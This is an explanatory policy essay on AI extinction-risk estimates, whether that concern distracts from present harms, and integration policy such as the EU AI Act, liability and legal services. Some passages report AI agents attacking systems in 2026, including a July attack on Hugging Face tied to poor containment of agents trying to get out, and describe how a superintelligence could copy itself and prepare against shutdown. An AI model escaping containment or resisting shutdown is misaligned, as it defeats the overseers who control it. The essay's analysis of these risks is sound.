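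Estimates depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that was asked nearly the same question as Grace's researchers. Even before the event began, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, presumably in part because worried people were more likely to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that different framings of a question produce substantially different results.

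Figures from well-known individuals are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10 percent to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent, but many are undated and "doom" can mean several things. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. Advocates still use such figures to support drastic policies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei's range among its reasons for a worldwide halt to the AI race.

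### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 members, who come from industry, universities and policy. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, and this is consistent with his view that forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects can be useful to governments.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, but not extinction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

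| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are more useful than a single probability of doom because people can check part of the reasoning. By 2030 it should be fairly clear which scenario was closer to the truth, and measurements such as METR's already give some indication. But nobody can check the estimated chance that very capable AI would go on to kill hundreds of millions of people.

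### What the number does to a budget

Economists often multiply the size of a loss by its probability to get an expected loss. Suppose extinction would kill 8 billion people, and two policies would each reduce its probability by a tenth. One is a research programme that costs $1 billion, and the other is a restriction on AI development that costs the world $10 trillion in lost growth.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per life, research | Cost per life, restriction |
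|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million | $12.50 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 | $1,250 | $12.5 million |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 800 | $1.25 million | $12.5 billion |

American regulators are generally willing to spend a little over $10 million to prevent one death. If the limit is $10 million, the research is worth funding at all three probabilities. The restriction's cost per death prevented is well below the limit at 10 percent, slightly above it at 0.1 percent and far above it at 0.0001 percent.

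None of these probabilities is far-fetched. Hubinger's estimate is higher than the first, the second lies between the superforecasters' medians for 2050 and 2100, and the third was their median for 2030. A government could therefore justify or reject the restriction by choosing which forecasters to believe or which date to ask about.

The reduction of a tenth is also a guess. If the research reduced the risk by only a hundredth, it would narrowly fail at the lowest probability. If the restriction made AI more dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it would lead to more deaths at every probability, and would do the most damage if the risk was high.

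The calculation also leaves out future generations. If it included 100 trillion people who might be born if humanity survives, even the restriction would cost only about $1 million per life at a probability of 0.0001 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. By counting enough future lives, a government could justify almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imaginable path to extinction.

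### Can governments set "speculative" risks aside?

A risk can be large even if estimates of it are unreliable. The AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming, without saying so, that people who are uncertain enough should act as if they were sure of being safe. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when its true level may be zero. The AI Futures Project reads this label as advice to give the risk low priority, though it admits that they don't explicitly recommend this.

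The project's first objection is that the label "speculative" doesn't separate AI from nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as non-speculative. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war by 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten in their estimates of a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 without agreeing on the probability of war.

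The two risks still differ. Nuclear weapons are known to work and governments could fire them, but nobody knows whether a future AI would seek power over people. Research might show that it wouldn't, which is a good reason to fund that research, but a government still has to decide what to do while it waits for the results.

The project's second objection is that people who wait for firm evidence can lose the chance to act. It cites a March 3, 2020 column by the economist Tyler Cowen about two ways of thinking about COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world rarely changes quickly. If cases double every three days, 100 infections become about 100,000 in a month, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late to contain the virus.

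The project admits that other scares proved unfounded, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The danger from COVID was easier to estimate, because doctors could count the sick and earlier pandemics had shown what a virus could do. With AI, researchers can measure growth in capability but have no record of the kind of harm they fear. The COVID analogy therefore supports preparing early better than it supports any particular estimate of the danger.

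The harm from governments waiting to act depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, they can learn from smaller accidents and tighten the rules. If AI research accelerates sharply, they may have only months between the first convincing evidence of danger and a system they can't control. Anthropic's doubled pace makes waiting riskier than it seemed in 2024, though it isn't direct evidence about extinction.

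### Costly restrictions and cheap precautions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that how much evidence a government needs should depend on what it wants to do. In their view, a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would mainly harm the people and companies that benefit from those models. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and they decline to examine why forecasters might have underestimated the risk.

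This is a reasonable principle for deciding when a government may use force, but a poor way to estimate the size of a risk. Someone who looks only for upward errors will always conclude that the estimates are too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their 2024 essay, replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. He added that if forecasts are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the two can't be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. His second point is a fair criticism of the essay, which asserted that restrictions would probably backfire but left the argument for later.

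In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, argues that assigning probabilities even to rare or unique events can be useful for policy. This makes disagreements visible, since two officials who both call a risk "serious" may not realise that one means 1 percent and the other 50. But numbers don't always help people understand each other. While leading the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan bewildered experts by offering an estimate of 15 percent as a sign of optimism.

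Low estimates can also mislead. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to make governments impose protections first. Their forecasts depend on governments acting, so a government can't use them as a reason to do nothing. To choose a policy, it would need estimates of the risk with and without it, which forecasters rarely give.

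Forecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 percent chance, that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Both groups most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A government could use these forecasts to justify stronger protection for hospitals and power grids without choosing a probability of extinction.

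## Does concern about extinction draw attention from present harms?

Some critics object more to the attention extinction risk receives than to the estimates of that risk. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The present harms critics cite usually include biased decisions, lost privacy, deepfakes and lost jobs.

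Geoffrey Hinton gave these critics a good example in 2023. CNN asked him why he had not spoken up for Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and lost her job in 2020 after raising concerns about present harms. He answered that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the idea of AI taking over. The Boston Globe's *AI’s future worries us. So does AI’s present* (2023) criticises him for this, although its writers were research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that May.

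The complaint combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. Talk of extinction might make the public worry less about present harms. It might divert money and lawmakers' time from addressing those harms. It might also serve AI companies by making their products look powerful and encouraging rules that suit large firms.

### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the complaint as critics usually make it in the media:

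1. Talk of extinction risk increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets AI companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the investment and the fear. Executives already had influence because of their wealth, and those in industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down risks. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024, Google withdrew Gemini's image generator because it produced biased and historically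 inaccurate pictures. Politicians also still act on present harms. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The second premise holds only if attention to one risk reduces attention to another, but alarm about AI could also lead to more rules of every kind. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs. Removing biased and abusive text from training data, for instance, might do little to prevent extinction.

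These examples show that politicians and companies still deal with present harms, but they don't show how much more both would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

### What the public worries about

The claim about public concern is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

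Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

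The headlines about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The changes relative to the control group were:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
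|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 rise in February remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without a correction, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold even if none were true.

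The only sign of distraction in these results is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the same effect, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans. In June, participants in every group also thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

Other evidence also suggests extinction does not dominate public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more when a message described nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They ran the test before Jacob Coxon's resignation made extinction front-page news.

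The reaction to Coxon is better evidence that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the real attacks by AI agents over the summer of 2026 got far less coverage than his resignation and predictions. But they also say the attacks would have got little coverage anyway, because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people. The warnings may even have helped people learn about the attacks. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published that September, cites both Coxon's warning and a long list of the incidents to demand aggressive regulation.

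Survey experiments cannot show what happens in a legislature. A participant can rate two dangers as very serious, but a committee has to divide its limited time between them. Reading five headlines is also very different from hearing the same warning for years. Public concern is only loosely connected to what governments do about AI, since only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important issue, according to Gallup polls that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

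### What lawmakers spend their time on

If fear of extinction were crowding out other subjects in Washington, it should appear often in federal documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 684 federal documents about AI, from January 2020 to January 2026, by the risks they address. They include proposals as well as laws and orders in force. A document counts as detailed on a risk if it clearly describes measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more.

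| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competition that encourages unsafe releases | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

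Less than 6 percent of the documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, the risk at the centre of the extinction argument. Privacy appears almost five times as often and discrimination more than twice as often. Federal policy does neglect jobs and the environment, as critics say, but it neglects misaligned AI about as much. Hung and colleagues suggest another reason social harms are neglected, that people find it hard to agree on fairness and distribution.

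The count gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and it leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those against discrimination. Some documents about dangerous capabilities or competition may also reflect fears of catastrophe. The study ends eight months before Coxon's resignation, so it cannot show whether the resignation changed anything.

State laws also deal mostly with present harms. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 state AI laws enacted by July 1. Fourteen regulate companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws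 Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026), which counts fewer laws, lists oversight of those models as one of six themes, alongside others such as education, health care and privacy.

Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against one present harm, discrimination by algorithms. In Colorado, for example, legislators greatly narrowed a law they had passed in 2024. Pressure from the White House is a more likely cause than concern about extinction. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but said the federal government should not override state rules on child safety. States then passed many child safety laws.

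The critics have somewhat better evidence from Congress. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, focuses on the most powerful models and would override some state laws on AI development for three years. But Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) notes that the bill would leave much existing state law intact.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, which Bareis and colleagues see as a sign that such fears already shape policy. Yet the EU's AI Act bans some present uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk, so her speech did not prevent Europe from acting on present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that in Britain, a House of Lords committee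 called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee did not, however, rule out catastrophe.

### Where the money goes

Philanthropy is a more plausible place for distraction, because a few donors with strong views about extinction can direct a lot of money. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They also describe how its money can reach lawmakers. A fellowship it funded placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

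This shows influence, but funding for alignment distracts from AI's present harms only if the money would otherwise have been spent on reducing them. Open Philanthropy also funded global health and farm animal welfare, so it might have spent the money on malaria nets rather than research on biased algorithms. Erich Grunewald, whose 2023 analysis Swoboda and colleagues cite, found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued as concern about extinction grew.

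Loi and colleagues' deeper objection is that donors who count future generations will always put extinction ahead of present harms. Someone who set priorities only by that calculation would neglect present harms. But a person can fear extinction without counting future generations. If Evan Hubinger's estimate were right, the danger to people alive today would be reason enough to act.

### Do companies profit from fear?

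The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI helps companies raise money and makes their plans seem inevitable. It thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they portray flawed products as all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. In its view, they also reduce the policy debate to whether AI development should go faster or slower. It wants nurses, parents and workers to have a say in whether and how institutions use AI.

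Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore fund safety research and appear responsible without changing what it sells. An online essay, *AGI Hype*, sets out the industry's interests in a table:

| | Rules aimed at today's AI | Rules aimed at AGI |
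|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Unclear for industry | Unclear for industry |
| AGI does not arrive | Bad for industry | Good for industry |

A company seems better off with rules aimed at AGI only if they replace rules on today's AI, and California has passed both kinds. Rules on advanced models can also cost companies money now. For example, Illinois requires independent safety audits of the most powerful models.

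Such costs could still favour large firms over small ones. A $5 million audit would be trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Laws that apply only to the largest models exempt most start-ups, but not those trying to build such a model.

The companies do not seem to welcome these laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, while Anthropic cautiously supported it after amendments. The Boston Globe article offers an explanation for both the warnings and the lobbying. Companies say they want regulation in theory but resist proposals that would interfere with their business, so warnings that do not lead to new laws may serve as free advertising.

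Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* concludes that if the warnings about AI risk were marketing, they were "a massive failure". It points out that by autumn 2026 politicians were using them to demand hearings and pauses, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Many people who warn of extinction also have no AI product to sell. Hinton left Google and Coxon left Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at a non-profit. They may have other incentives. Big Technology notes that critics of AI companies can win book deals and podcast appearances, but those don't depend on selling AI.

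This doesn't refute the science writer Philip Ball, who made the industry-interest argument in Prospect in 2026. Ball thinks that technology leaders have come to believe their own myth, so his argument doesn't depend on their being insincere. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warning that if governments regulate "a future fantasy", they "lose sight of where the real power lies". Like Emily Bender, Ball also objects to how readily journalists defer to the people who build AI. That objection applies to Coxon as much as to a chief executive, because leaving a company does not make someone an expert on how societies respond to technology.

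But a person's motive or background cannot settle whether a claim is true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, argue that AI bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI may also be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the reverse, that the warnings are sincere but wrong. Motive matters most when a claim rests only on someone's word, so it is a good reason to discount a chief executive's unexplained probability of doom. Outside researchers investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, so motive is a poor reason to dismiss it.

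### Would work on present harms be enough?

Some critics argue that society has little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over, because the remedies for present harms would also reduce the risk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed or weak regulation, which society already has good reasons to reduce.

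Swoboda and colleagues doubt both the argument's starting point and its last step. Several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their work. A defender can reply that failing to foresee the combination is a human failing too, but by that standard every technological disaster is a human failing, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. To find out which failings matter most, researchers may have to study the scenarios that the argument treats as unnecessary. In the July attack, for example, poor containment was a familiar kind of mistake, but OpenAI could not have known how much containment it needed without studying how agents try to get out.

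Richards and colleagues also argue that people will have many chances to intervene. People could keep the economy dependent on humans, decide not to build a superintelligence, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would have a real opportunity to stop at these points. They argue that a superintelligence, once it exists, could hack its way to resources, copy itself to other computers and prepare for a shutdown. These abilities follow fairly easily from the definition of superintelligence, so the argument will not convince anyone who doubts that such a system is possible.

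Their doubts about the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system, don't depend on that definition. People would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous and then agree to stop, but no leading AI company joined the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter. The events of 2026 were a partial test. OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, which supports the worry about recognition. Its two pauses show that a company can stop when it has clear evidence of a problem, but they were short and covered only its own models.

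## What would a policy of integrating AI into society involve?

Integration policy mostly applies once a model exists and a hospital, school or employer wants to use it. It covers what they may do with the model, who pays if it goes wrong and how to help people whose work it changes. Critics who call AGI risk overstated want governments to put most of their effort into this kind of policy. Much of it already exists, but there is little evidence on how well most of it works.

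### Rules for particular uses

Mueller argues that governments should regulate uses of AI instead of treating "AI" as one thing. A program that reads X-rays and a program that steers a car can both kill someone, but in different ways, and the officials who understand each danger work in different agencies. Under his approach, medical regulators would deal with AI in medical devices, and road safety regulators with AI in vehicles.

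California can already act against one company's driverless taxis without deciding anything about AI in general. In October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, while Cruise's rival Waymo continued to operate.

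However, products can escape review by sector regulators. Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases, reached American hospitals without Food and Drug Administration review because software that only advises doctors could fall outside the definition of a medical device. General-purpose models make this problem worse. The same chatbot may advise patients, draft contracts and tutor children, so one fault can appear in several sectors, and no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

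### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act is a single law for all sectors, but its strictest duties for ordinary products depend on what a system is for. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists high-risk areas including employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A second high-risk group is AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and aircraft equipment.

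Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the company to identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and to check its training data for bias. It must test the software before selling it, using measures of success chosen in advance. The software must keep logs automatically, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. A person must be able to understand and overrule the software's output, and to stop the software. The company must also help that person guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily.

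These rules might not have caught the fault in the sepsis tool. Developers must state what their data are supposed to measure, which could have led someone to notice that an antibiotic prescription means a doctor has already made a diagnosis. But under the Act, testing only "may include" real-world conditions, and the sepsis tool looked accurate until hospitals used it. For a fault like that, the Act's requirement to monitor a product after its sale probably matters more than the tests beforehand.

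Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most transparency duties, including watermarks on the output of new generative systems |
| December 2, 2026 | Watermarks for generative systems already on the market before August |
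| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products |

Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, also took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

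The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) attributes the implementation problems partly to member states, which were slow to name the authorities that will enforce the Act, and partly to late technical standards. Until those standards define how accurate software must be, companies can't easily show that theirs is accurate enough. The 16-month delay for stand-alone systems therefore has a practical justification, but it also leaves Europe without results from its main experiment in governing the use of AI.

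The amendments also move the Act a little closer to Mueller's approach. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* explains that the EU can limit the Act's application where the law for a sector, such as toys or medical devices, already contains similar requirements for AI, and rely on that law instead.

### Who pays for mistakes

Liability law can apply to uses of AI that no regulator has thought about. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

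The sum was tiny, but the principle changes a company's incentives. Suppose a chatbot's mistakes cost customers $1 million a year, and a team of checkers could prevent half of those losses for $400,000 a year. Hiring the checkers would save the company $100,000 a year if it had to compensate its customers, but would cost it $400,000 a year if it didn't.

Liability works only if the victims know what happened and can prove it. An airline passenger has a transcript, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application. The logs required by the AI Act should help in such cases. Liability also works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, since a bankrupt company can't pay. It can also discourage useful products when it is unclear what the law forbids, as the American market for legal help shows.

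### Workers and schools

Governments can fund training, and employers can provide it. The original AI Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. According to White & Case, the amended version requires companies only to help staff develop that understanding. The change reduces a company's legal risk if some employees never learn and makes the duty harder to enforce.

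Training can help people move to better jobs. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that prepare low-paid workers for particular industries, and found large and lasting gains in earnings. The programmes screened applicants and trained them for jobs that employers were trying to fill. It is less clear that the same methods would help an experienced translator whose occupation is shrinking.

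Unions can also negotiate over AI directly. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, American screenwriters won an agreement that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. The agreement protects writers who have work but doesn't oblige studios to hire any.

The two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced in September 2026 that they would restrict students' use of generative AI for now. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

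There is little evidence on whether such bans are wise. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. That finding is a reason not to let students hand in essays written by a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether schools should allow AI tutors, which a total ban also excludes.

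The districts could help answer the question when they lift the restrictions. If Los Angeles chose at random which schools got AI tutors first, researchers could compare pupils at those schools with pupils at schools that were still waiting.

### Public services and measurement

Public agencies can adopt AI themselves, and the gains could be large where people wait months for a decision. One early report suggests that AI helps Brazil's courts resolve cases faster. But speed alone is a poor measure of success. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian programme known as Robodebt used a simple automated formula to find supposed overpayments of benefits. The formula spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while they were rightly claiming benefits. The government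 demanded money from more than 400,000 people before it admitted that the method was unlawful.

Under Robodebt, which didn't use modern AI, officials largely stopped checking pay records with employers and left people to disprove the debts themselves. A better model wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. An agency that adopts AI needs to keep enough staff to investigate complaints, even if that reduces the savings.

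Governments also need to know where people use AI and with what results. The American survey of work hours covers where people use it, though it relies on workers' memories. The EU will have a public database of high-risk systems, and the Council notes that companies must register even systems they consider exempt, so officials can check whether the exemption applies. Neither source records whether patients recovered faster or defendants got fairer hearings. Agencies would have to collect data on such outcomes before and after they adopt a system.

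### What it would take to make legal help cheaper

The case for adapting institutions to AI is especially clear in legal services. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI won't make lawyers cheaper by default, though many people expect it to. They distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as the end of a dispute. AI makes outputs cheaper, but outcomes also depend on the rules, the other side and the judge.

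AI could help people respond when debt collectors sue them. Such lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and more than 70 percent of defendants lose because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit. New York created a form with boxes to tick, but defendants still have to decide whether to invoke "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long, a term that a chatbot could explain in seconds.

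The obstacle is that most states forbid people without a licence from practising law, and it is unclear whether the ban covers software. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with New York's form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. It won at first, but an appeals court overturned the decision because the judge had used the wrong legal test. A company that offers an AI version faces the same uncertainty and could be fined or even criminally charged.

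For these defendants, a clear licensing rule might be enough, because their main problem is not replying at all. A lawsuit between two companies is different. Suppose each side's lawyers spend 100 hours on documents at $300 an hour, so each client pays $30,000. AI then halves the time each document takes. If the lawyers file the same documents, each bill falls to $15,000. But if each side files twice as many to gain an advantage, each client still pays $30,000, neither is closer to winning, and the judge has twice as much to read.

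Curl and colleagues think something similar happened when documents became digital. Documents became easier to search, but lawyers could demand far more of them. One association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page that appears at trial. Among America's 200 largest companies, average yearly spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Those figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the companies may have faced more or larger lawsuits. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show what digitisation caused.

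If AI does make it cheaper to sue, judges become the bottleneck. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's rough estimate is that AI will increase the volume of litigation two to five times. Courts would then have to make people wait longer, give each case less attention or let machines do more of the judging. Curl and colleagues discuss reforms for each obstacle:

| Obstacle | Reform | Who acts | Position so far |
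|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Let trained non-lawyers do some legal work | States | Seven states have done so and ten are considering it |
| Ownership of law firms | Let outsiders invest and share fees | State supreme courts | Arizona and Utah have tried it |
| Competition between lawyers | Appoint neutral experts and managers for complex cases | Judges | Judges already have the power but need not use it |
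| Judges' time | Appoint more judges | Congress and state legislatures | Politically difficult |

The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of Arizona and Utah. In both states, lawyers and business groups asked the state supreme court to restrict the new kinds of firm. Arizona's court refused, and the number of authorised firms grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah's court raised its entry requirements, and the number fell from 39 to 11.

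Utah's regulator had received only 20 complaints in total, which Curl and colleagues treat as a sign that consumers suffered little harm. This is weak evidence, because they also explain that clients struggle to judge legal work even after a case ends, so a client who lost because of a bad chatbot might blame the judge. The number of firms shows that the reform attracted suppliers, but not that prices fell.

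More judges would help, but Arbel calculates that even if the government gave the federal courts all $2.7 billion now spent on civil legal aid, their capacity would rise by at most 30 percent. Another option is to let an AI arbitrator decide a small case if both sides agree, while anyone who wants a human judge can still wait for one. That protects choice only if the agreement is voluntary, but companies often put arbitration clauses in contracts that customers can't negotiate.

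AI may also lower legal costs without any reform. In a 2017 survey, lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day, and spent much of the rest finding clients and doing paperwork. At the average rate of $260 an hour, they earned $52 for each hour worked, before expenses. AI could let small firms serve more people by handling the paperwork, without itself giving any legal advice. Work with no opposing side, such as drafting a will, could also get cheaper straight away.

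Better tools could still go mostly to people who can already afford lawyers. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Tech Opens Potential for Affordable Legal Help*, a former managing partner of a large law firm warns that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor clients unless somebody deals with its price. Some companies use income from corporate clients to fund cheaper versions for non-profits.

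### Could people lose control by small steps?

All these policies assume that people will remain able to set the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose this ability without any AI rebelling or seizing power, through a series of ordinary decisions to let AI do jobs that it does better or more cheaply than people.

They start from the reasons institutions serve people. Some are formal controls, such as elections and consumer choice. Others come from dependence, since governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. A government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages would soon run short of money if it treated workers so badly that they went on strike or emigrated. If a few AI companies provided that 80 percent instead, the government would have much less reason to care what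 workers want and much more reason to please the companies.

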